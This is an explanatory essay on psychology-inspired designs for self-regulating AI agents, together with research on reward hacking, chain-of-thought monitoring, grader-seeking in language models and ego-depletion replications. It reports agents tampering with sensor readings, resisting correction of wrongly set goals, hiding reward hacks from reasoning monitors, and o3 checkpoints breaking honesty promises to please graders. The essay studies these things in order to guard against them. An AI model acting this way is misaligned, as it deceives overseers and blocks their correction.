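The proof applies equally to good and badly written goals. Suppose the robot's utility is 1 whenever the gauge reads at least 80. A realistic robot would keep this function but might still alter the gauge, because its current function assigns a utility of 1 even if the reading is altered. Everitt and colleagues call such tampering with evidence wireheading and treat it as a separate problem.

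One remedy is to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw readings, which is the idea Hibbard's title refers to. If the robot's goal is for its battery to actually hold 80 percent, and it knows it has just added 15 to every reading, it can work out that a reading of 80 means the charge is still 65. To do this, it needs a good enough model and must keep track of the change.

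A stable goal also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the designer entered 2,000 parcels instead of 20 as the loading bay's set point, a realistic robot has a reason to resist the correction, because by its present utility function the corrected bay would be permanently 1,980 parcels short. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems of realistic agents, and add that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns would have a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Resistance to change, which Muraven counts as a strength of his design, is a strength only if the designers get the goals right the first time.

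### What would keep feedback honest?

Muraven similarly says that feedback should be "difficult to ignore, resistant to change and not easily substituted". He thinks emotions provide this kind of feedback in people, since they seem to be a largely innate part of the nervous system. People can still change how they feel without making progress, for example by taking drugs. He names social disapproval as the check on this, so even in people, part of the enforcement comes from outside. He doesn't propose an equivalent for machines.

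Another part of his design conflicts with this demand. He wants the agent to recalibrate its criteria after repeated successes or failures so that its feelings stay fairly stable. If a worn gripper slowed the robot's loading, the expected rate would drop to match and hide the decline, as happens with expectations learned from recent weeks. This has the same effect as lowering the charge target to 65. A fixed minimum would help, such as the rate the robot needs to fill the lorries on time.

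Engineers can enforce much of the demand from outside the planner. Code in the scaffold can hold the robot at the charger when its charge is low, so the planner can't ignore the reading. The engineers can restrict calibration changes to themselves. A meter in the charger can record the energy supplied, so that a rise in the robot's charge reading without any charging counts as an anomaly. Meta-levels that monitor each other could compare the meter's record with the robot's reading.

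Everitt and colleagues expect that it would be hard to stop highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, so they would rather build agents that don't want to. For a warehouse robot, restricting access is probably much easier than getting its motives right. The motive they describe also protects only the goal, so the gauge would need its own protection anyway.

### A penalty that changed the record

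People can check a language model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can spoil this record. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut the designers didn't intend) was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

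During the run, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61 percent, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common, so judging the model by its vocabulary would have been misleading. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

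The penalty responded partly to the model's wording, so training changed the wording without the model needing to plan any of it. In a comparable run, Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, and hacking-related terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which supports this explanation. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

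Written reasoning may become a poorer record even without such a penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models tended to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what they write in it. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

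Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them after training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. However, the method still rewards a measured quantity, and reasoning can predict an answer well without being easy for a person to follow.

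### Serving the grader or the user

A robot that aims for an 80 percent charge and one that aims for a gauge reading of 80 both drive to the charger, and an observer can't tell them apart until the gauge is wrong. Language models pose the same problem because an automated grader scores their answers during reinforcement learning. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and it earns the same score either way as long as the grader rewards the right things.

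Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as blog posts and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the gap is

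R(grader prefers comprehensions) − R(users prefer comprehensions)

If the shares are 70 and 20 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points and the model sides with the grader. A gap of −50 would mean it sides with users. The documents have to mention both parties, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume users like it too. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

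The researchers first tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to favor the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the versions' preferences changed comparatively little over training.

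In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
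| Later | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The gap matters more than the separate figures. Both sets of documents made the earlier version much more honest than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested, and the upward trend was stronger in some tests than in others. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

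Learning to cheat may make a model more responsive to its grader in general. After training that rewarded hacking, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away. Developers normally correct a model by penalising bad behaviour, but a reward-seeking model may learn only what the grader rewards in that situation. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Anthropic found signs of such beliefs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning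 mentioned grading.

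## How far do these designs rest on psychology, and does that psychology hold up?

Muraven wants an agent's feedback to be as hard to alter as he thinks human emotions are, and he also models most of the rest of his design on people. If some of that psychology is wrong, how much this weakens the design depends on how the designer used it.

Designers can use psychology as a source of ideas. For example, a designer might read that people tire of a task, build something similar into a warehouse robot and measure whether it delivers more parcels. The result holds even if the psychological theory is false, because the theory was only used to suggest the experiment.

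Psychology can also serve as evidence that a mechanism works. A designer who hasn't tested the robot may argue that the mechanism will work because it works in people. If people turn out to have no such mechanism, the argument fails, although the robot might still do well in a test.

Some designers go further and expect a machine to behave acceptably because it resembles people. For that to follow, the psychological theory has to be correct, the machine has to resemble people in the relevant ways, and human behaviour has to be safe enough to copy.

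| Mechanism | Where the psychology comes in | What the designer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Hardly at all, since psychologists took it from engineers | Ideas |
| Two levels | Nelson and Narens's division of human thinking | Ideas |
| Goal hierarchy | Lists of basic human motives | Ideas and, for Muraven, human-compatible behaviour |
| Goal fatigue | Ego depletion | Ideas, evidence and, for Muraven, human-compatible behaviour |
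| Emotion-like signals | Theories of what emotions are for | Ideas, and evidence where nobody has tested the signal in a machine |

### What designers borrow

Nolte and colleagues recorded which theories of human thinking had inspired each architecture in their review. Many designers wanted their systems to be psychologically plausible, and some built in a specific theory. ArmarX implements a 1968 account that divides human memory into several stores, and FAtiMA uses a 1988 model of emotions. Publications on older systems such as Soar and ACT-R cite so much research that the reviewers could not fully describe what inspired those systems.

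Three of the designs assign their components to regions of the brain. The BICA family places its memories of its own thinking in the hippocampus and part of the neocortex, while ACNF and D20 place theirs in the prefrontal cortex. The programs would run exactly as before if researchers showed that either placement was wrong.

Designers most often borrow the two-level arrangement from psychology, but Nolte and colleagues report that psychologists don't agree on whether people have one meta-level, several, or a single unified system. They also mention a theory by Fletcher and Carruthers that metacognition emerges from several reasoning systems working together, with no part of the mind dedicated to it. None of the surveyed architectures implements this theory. Designers may have chosen two levels partly because that arrangement is easy to program.

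Only a third of the named architectures build on the principles and algorithms of an earlier one, so a mechanism that works in one system is seldom tested in another.

PRODIGY, a planner from around 1990, is the exception. Its designers dismissed any resemblance to human thinking as a coincidence and described their goal as "reengineering cognition the way it ought to be". PRODIGY searches through sequences of actions and learns rules about which ones to try first. It keeps a new rule only if the rule should save more search time than it takes to keep checking whether the rule applies. PRODIGY uses this test to monitor and correct its own reasoning, and the justification for the test is entirely arithmetic. For example, if a rule takes a hundredth of a second to check and PRODIGY checks it 1,000 times while planning a route, the rule has to save more than ten seconds per route.

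IBM's engineers arrived at a similar set of parts in the early 2000s, when large computer systems were becoming too complicated for administrators to manage by hand. In their design, a program would monitor a system, analyse the data, plan a change and execute it, with all four steps using a shared store of knowledge. Suppose an online shop's pages start to load slowly. The program detects the delay, determines that two servers can't handle the number of visitors, plans to start a third and then starts it.

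MIDCA's metacognitive cycle has counterparts to all four steps of IBM's loop, plus phases for committing to goals and dropping them. In IBM's design, administrators set the main goals, and might require every page to load within two seconds. IBM's engineers named their programme "autonomic computing" after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and digestion, but their loop didn't depend on a theory of how people think. The most likely reason for the overlap is that any system that manages itself has to find out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out.

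Some architectures are designed to explain how people think. CLARION's developers, for example, checked whether it makes the same mistakes as people, such as being too confident in wrong answers. Reproducing those mistakes is a success for a psychological model, but the same overconfidence would be a fault in a warehouse robot.

### The argument from human success

Muraven's design relies on psychology for more than ideas. In his two papers, he assumes that evolution and upbringing have led people to pursue goals optimally, and he presents people as a system that is already "proven to work".

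Muraven has a reasonable case, because human self-regulation has a track record that a control system invented from scratch would lack. People work unsupervised for years and adapt to obstacles that nobody predicted without losing sight of their long-term goals. Very few pursue a single goal to the exclusion of everything else, which is the failure he most wants to prevent in machines. Nobody has to specify most of their goals either, since the same wish to feel competent makes a baby explore a room and an adult take up a hobby. When someone's goals do fall out of balance, as in addiction, treatment usually aims to improve their self-regulation, which suggests to Muraven that the underlying goals are sound.

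The word "optimal" is hard to defend, though, even with Muraven's own sources. The formula he recommends for choosing goals comes from a theory whose main example is procrastination. He also cites research showing that people who were worse at suppressing competing desires had more problems at school, at work and in life. If weakening suppression protects people from obsession, it also seems to do them considerable harm.

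Evolution also selects for different traits from those a designer would want. It favours traits that helped people's ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those traits made them happy, efficient or kind to strangers. A liking for sugar was useful when food was scarce but is harmful now that sugar is easy to get. Similarly, a trait that served people well in small groups might serve a robot badly in a warehouse, where it can copy its software, work all night and exchange data with a thousand others.

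Muraven's treatment of failures makes his argument nearly impossible to test. He describes addiction, obsession and self-harm as malfunctions of self-regulation, and suggests that human misery comes from such malfunctions rather than from people's basic goals. By that definition, a properly working human control system never becomes obsessive, because obsession counts as a malfunction. But an engineer needs to know how often robots with this design would fail, for example by becoming obsessed with one goal, whatever the cause.

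He also considers a dictator who jails opponents and believes that this is good for society. He says theories of self-regulation suggest that people have checks on such self-deception. But one obvious check is other people's disapproval, which a dictator can silence. The example suggests that human goals are safest in people with limited power, which is a poor reason to trust those goals in a more powerful machine.

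Finally, the success of human self-regulation as a whole doesn't show that each part contributes to it. People who regulate themselves well also sleep, talk to friends and fear punishment, so they could still manage well if goal fatigue made no difference or did slight harm. Finding out what fatigue does requires comparing agents that have it with otherwise identical agents that don't.

### Would human-like goals make an agent safe?

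Muraven claims that an agent that starts from human goals is "innately aligned with human goals". This confuses two kinds of goal. A robot can have the same kind of goal as its owner, such as gaining resources for itself, or it can have the goal of helping its owner gain resources. In the first case, the robot and its owner may compete because their goals are alike, as two people do when they want the same parking space.

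Muraven uses a list of human motives grouped into clusters. The relatedness cluster includes friendship and acceptance, but also dominance. The competence cluster includes gaining control and increasing one's resources, and the avoidance cluster includes escaping harm. A robot with these motives might occupy the charger longer than it needs to, or treat an engineer who comes to switch it off as a threat. The list also includes helping others, but in people that motive competes with the rest.

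Elsewhere, Muraven recommends top-level goals that serve the welfare of humanity. Such goals would be better, but a robot wouldn't get them by copying people, most of whom care far more about themselves and those close to them than about humanity. Someone would have to define welfare and decide how to measure it, which is a large part of the problem that human-like goals were supposed to avoid.

Muraven doesn't treat the resemblance to people as a guarantee. He accepts that goals develop through training, so nobody can be sure of the result, and that each trained agent may need its own tests. He suggests starting with well-known dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. That is sensible, but the reassurance then comes from the tests, which an agent with no resemblance to people could also take.

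### What the ego-depletion experiments found

Muraven bases goal fatigue on ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited resource, so using some on one task leaves less for the next. He co-wrote the two papers that introduced the theory in 1998.

In the usual experiment, half of the participants do a task that requires self-control, while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on this second task.

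Researchers report the result as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The robot's trips normally use 10 points of charge, with a standard deviation of 2, so a rough floor that raises the average to 14 has an effect of d = 2. An effect of d = 0.06 would raise the average to only 10.12.

A 2010 review of published experiments found an average effect size of d = 0.62 for ego depletion. But *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) acknowledges that a later analysis found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and that the corrected figure was close to zero. This inflation can happen when journals publish small studies with striking results and the others go unpublished.

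In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories run the same experiment on 2,141 people, with the methods fixed in advance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the tasks. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a button whenever they saw an "e", but those in the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then had to pick the odd digit out of three, which is harder when the digit's value doesn't match its position, as in 112, than when it does, as in 121. The overall depletion effect was d = 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

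Supporters of the theory objected to the first task. In the original version, participants first form a habit of crossing out every "e" and then have to override it. Dang (2016), in a commentary also called *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that the replication had left out the habit-forming stage, so the task may have required too little self-control to deplete participants. According to *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, two prominent supporters, Baumeister and Vohs, had suggested other tasks, but the project's leaders rejected them.

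Vohs then led a second project that was much harder for supporters to dismiss, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. Twenty laboratories used the task of crossing out letters, this time with the habit included, and then measured how long people persisted with puzzles, two of which were impossible. Sixteen asked people to write a story, which the depletion group had to do without the letters A or N, and then to estimate things like the number of seeds in a watermelon.

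The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. The depletion group found the first task far more demanding (d = 1.64), so the manipulation worked. But the effect on the second task was only 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3. Muraven's own laboratory, one of the 36, found a d of −0.02 with 86 people.

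A few results hinted at an effect. People in the depletion group gave up on the puzzles about 27 seconds sooner, after an average of about 16 minutes. The rules set in advance had excluded 30 percent of participants, and with everyone included, the effect rose to d = 0.08 and became statistically significant. The effect was also larger among people who said the first task had tired them. Vohs and colleagues treat the last two results as exploratory, because they did not plan those analyses in enough detail beforehand.

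The latest large study, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), used a much longer first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from something that appeared suddenly. The second task required them to respond to some signals and withhold responses to others. Across 14 samples totaling 2,078 people, the effect size (d) was between 0.31 and 0.35, and the results were very similar from sample to sample.

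The last column of the table gives the chance that a random member of the depletion group does worse than a random member of the other group, if scores follow a normal distribution. With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Evidence | People | d | Depleted person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 review of published studies | Many small studies | 0.62 | 67 percent |
| Hagger and colleagues | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51 percent |
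| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52 percent |
| Dang and colleagues | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59 to 60 percent |

The 2025 result lies well outside the interval that Vohs and colleagues found, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the length of the first task might. In the 2021 study, people exerted self-control for five to eight minutes. Dang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but a direct test would randomly assign people to five, fifteen or forty minutes of the same task.

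*The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay by a supporter of the theory, claims that journals began to reject positive results once the theory had a bad reputation. If so, the published record could now be too negative, just as it was probably too positive before 2010. Large studies with plans fixed in advance are the best protection against both biases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.62, a study needs about 40 people in each group, but it needs more than 4,300 in each group for d = 0.06.

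On this evidence, a few minutes of self-control have little or no effect on what people do next, while half an hour or more probably has a modest one.

### From ego depletion to goal fatigue

Even a large and reliable depletion effect would not establish goal fatigue. The experiments measure whether using self-control on one task makes people worse at another, but Muraven's mechanism requires that while an agent pursues one goal, the goals it is suppressing gradually regain their influence. None of these studies gave participants a rival goal and measured when they switched to it.

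A robot that faithfully copied ego depletion would be dangerous. Suppose it has spent an hour ignoring the charger to finish its deliveries, and must also resist taking a shortcut across a crowded walkway. If both depended on one limited supply of self-control, the hour of ignoring the charger would make it more likely to take the shortcut. Muraven presumably wants the robot to get worse at ignoring the charger while remaining just as good at avoiding the walkway. That would be useful, but it isn't ego depletion, because the two kinds of restraint would not draw on the same supply.

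The small effects also raise doubts that depletion keeps people from pursuing one goal endlessly. If several minutes of effort change people's later performance by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, they probably stop mostly for other reasons, such as hunger, sleepiness, boredom or a friend arriving.

### Why else might people get tired of a task?

The main rival to the resource theory explains mental fatigue by opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by continuing. Kurzban and colleagues, who proposed this account in 2013, describe the feeling of effort as a measure of "the costs – especially the opportunity cost – of continuing the task" (quoted in *When do we experience effort?*). On this view, fatigue signals that a person's attention might be worth more elsewhere, not that a resource has run out.

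*Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort during a simulated working day, points out that daydreaming is always available as an alternative to a task. A demanding task rules out daydreaming, so it has a higher opportunity cost and feels more tiring than an easy one. In the model, as *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* summarises it, fatigue grows over time because the expected benefit of giving a task full attention falls with experience. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) treats both fatigue and boredom as expected in an agent that manages these costs well.

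Suppose delivering is worth 6 points an hour to the robot, and charging is worth 9 points minus a tenth of the battery percentage. Charging is worth 1 point at 80 percent and 4 points at 50 percent, so the robot keeps delivering. Below 30 percent, charging is worth more than 6 points, and the robot switches to charging. Unlike simple goal fatigue, this rule takes the battery's charge into account.

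However, opportunity cost gives much weaker protection against a badly specified goal. If the designer again makes scanning parcels worth 30 points an hour and everything else worth 2, the robot loses only 2 points an hour by neglecting its other goals, so it never tires of scanning. Fatigue with a cap on each goal's strength would eventually have stopped it. The opportunity-cost robot stops only if the value of scanning falls with repetition. If that value halves every hour, for example, it drops below 2 points an hour after four hours.

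This weakens Muraven's argument from human experience. People tire even of valuable activities, and he takes this as a sign of a safeguard that works however good or bad the goals are. If people tire because something else has become more attractive, the safeguard depends on their values being roughly right, and an agent with badly wrong values would not have it.

A related account, the shifting-priorities model, holds that people who have exerted self-control become less willing to continue, though they are still able to. *Beyond limited resources* presents it as an alternative to the resource theory. Vohs and colleagues tested a prediction of the model by asking participants how motivated they had been during the second task. The two groups gave nearly the same answers (d = 0.04). This is only slight evidence against the model, because the groups also performed almost equally well, so there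 was hardly any decline for a loss of motivation to explain.

Several of these accounts could be partly right. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* describes three limits on effort from earlier research and adds a fourth. All four have rough equivalents in the robot:

| Limit | In people | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A task uses up fuel such as glucose | The battery runs down |
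| Opportunity cost | Another activity becomes more attractive | Another goal becomes more valuable |
| Structure | Several tasks compete for a few processing units | Two jobs need the same route planner |
| Weakening | Those units work less well after long use | A motor overheats |

The robot's limits on energy and processing don't depend on psychology. Of the four, only opportunity cost compares one goal with another, so it is the most useful to a designer deciding when an agent should switch goals. It may still be wrong about people. *When do we experience effort?* raises what it calls two decisive objections to explaining the feeling of effort by costs, and the question remains open.

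### Cues that activate goals

Muraven also relies on priming, in which a cue in the surroundings activates a goal. He adds that a goal can influence people without their being aware of it, and much of the research on this used cues whose purpose participants didn't notice. In a well-known 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues, people who searched a puzzle for words like "win" and "achieve" did better on later puzzles, apparently because the words had activated a goal of performing well.

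Such results have a mixed record. Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of the 2001 experiments with larger groups and reported in 2013 that they found neither effect. But in 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect size (d) of about 0.35, which they judged selective publication had inflated only slightly. The 2010 average for ego depletion also seemed reliable until large studies with plans fixed in advance cast doubt on it, so the priming figure needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on it.

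The robot has to respond to obvious cues, such as smoke or a new parcel, so it doesn't need subtle priming. A programmer can list these cues and give each one a priority. Sensitivity to incidental words would be a fault, as it was in the language-model traders that drifted from their assigned goal under the influence of news reports and emails.

### What survives if the findings are false

The feedback loop would work even if Carver and Scheier were completely wrong about human behaviour, because a correction that removes half of the error brings the battery's charge closer to 80 percent each time. Psychology could at most suggest new quantities for the loop to control, such as the speed of progress.

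The case for two levels doesn't depend on how people think either. Even if psychologists found that human metacognition has no separate level, a separate timer could still stop a frozen route planner. That finding might encourage designers to try other arrangements, including the ones that nobody in Nolte and colleagues' review has built.

A goal hierarchy is useful for much the same reason. The robot has to choose an aisle to reach the lorry, and reach the lorry to load a parcel, whatever the basic human motives are. But the claim that human-like goals make an agent safe fails even if the list of motives is accurate, because the list includes dominance and control.

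Goal fatigue is still usable as a timer that limits how long an agent pursues one goal. Its benefits and faults depend on the designer's choice of fatigue rate, recovery rate and margin, and ego depletion never provided values for these. But designers can no longer cite a record of success in people, so anyone who wants to use goal fatigue as a safeguard has to show in tests that it stops a robot with a bad goal without interrupting good work too often.

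Emotion-like signals can also be useful whether or not the psychology behind them is right. An alarm that stops the robot in front of a forklift is worth having if it prevents enough collisions, whether or not human intelligence requires emotion. A signal of slow progress could reveal a failing gripper even if people's feelings track something other than progress. A general mood is harder to justify without the human example, because separate records usually serve the robot better.

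The psychology does have to be right when an agent must predict people's behaviour. Suppose the robot shares its aisles with human workers and slows down whenever it predicts that they will be careless. If its predictions use the effect reported in 2010 for five minutes of concentration, it will slow down all day for a change in behaviour that the large studies could barely detect. If its predictions ignore concentration altogether, it may drive too fast near someone who has been checking labels for 40 minutes.
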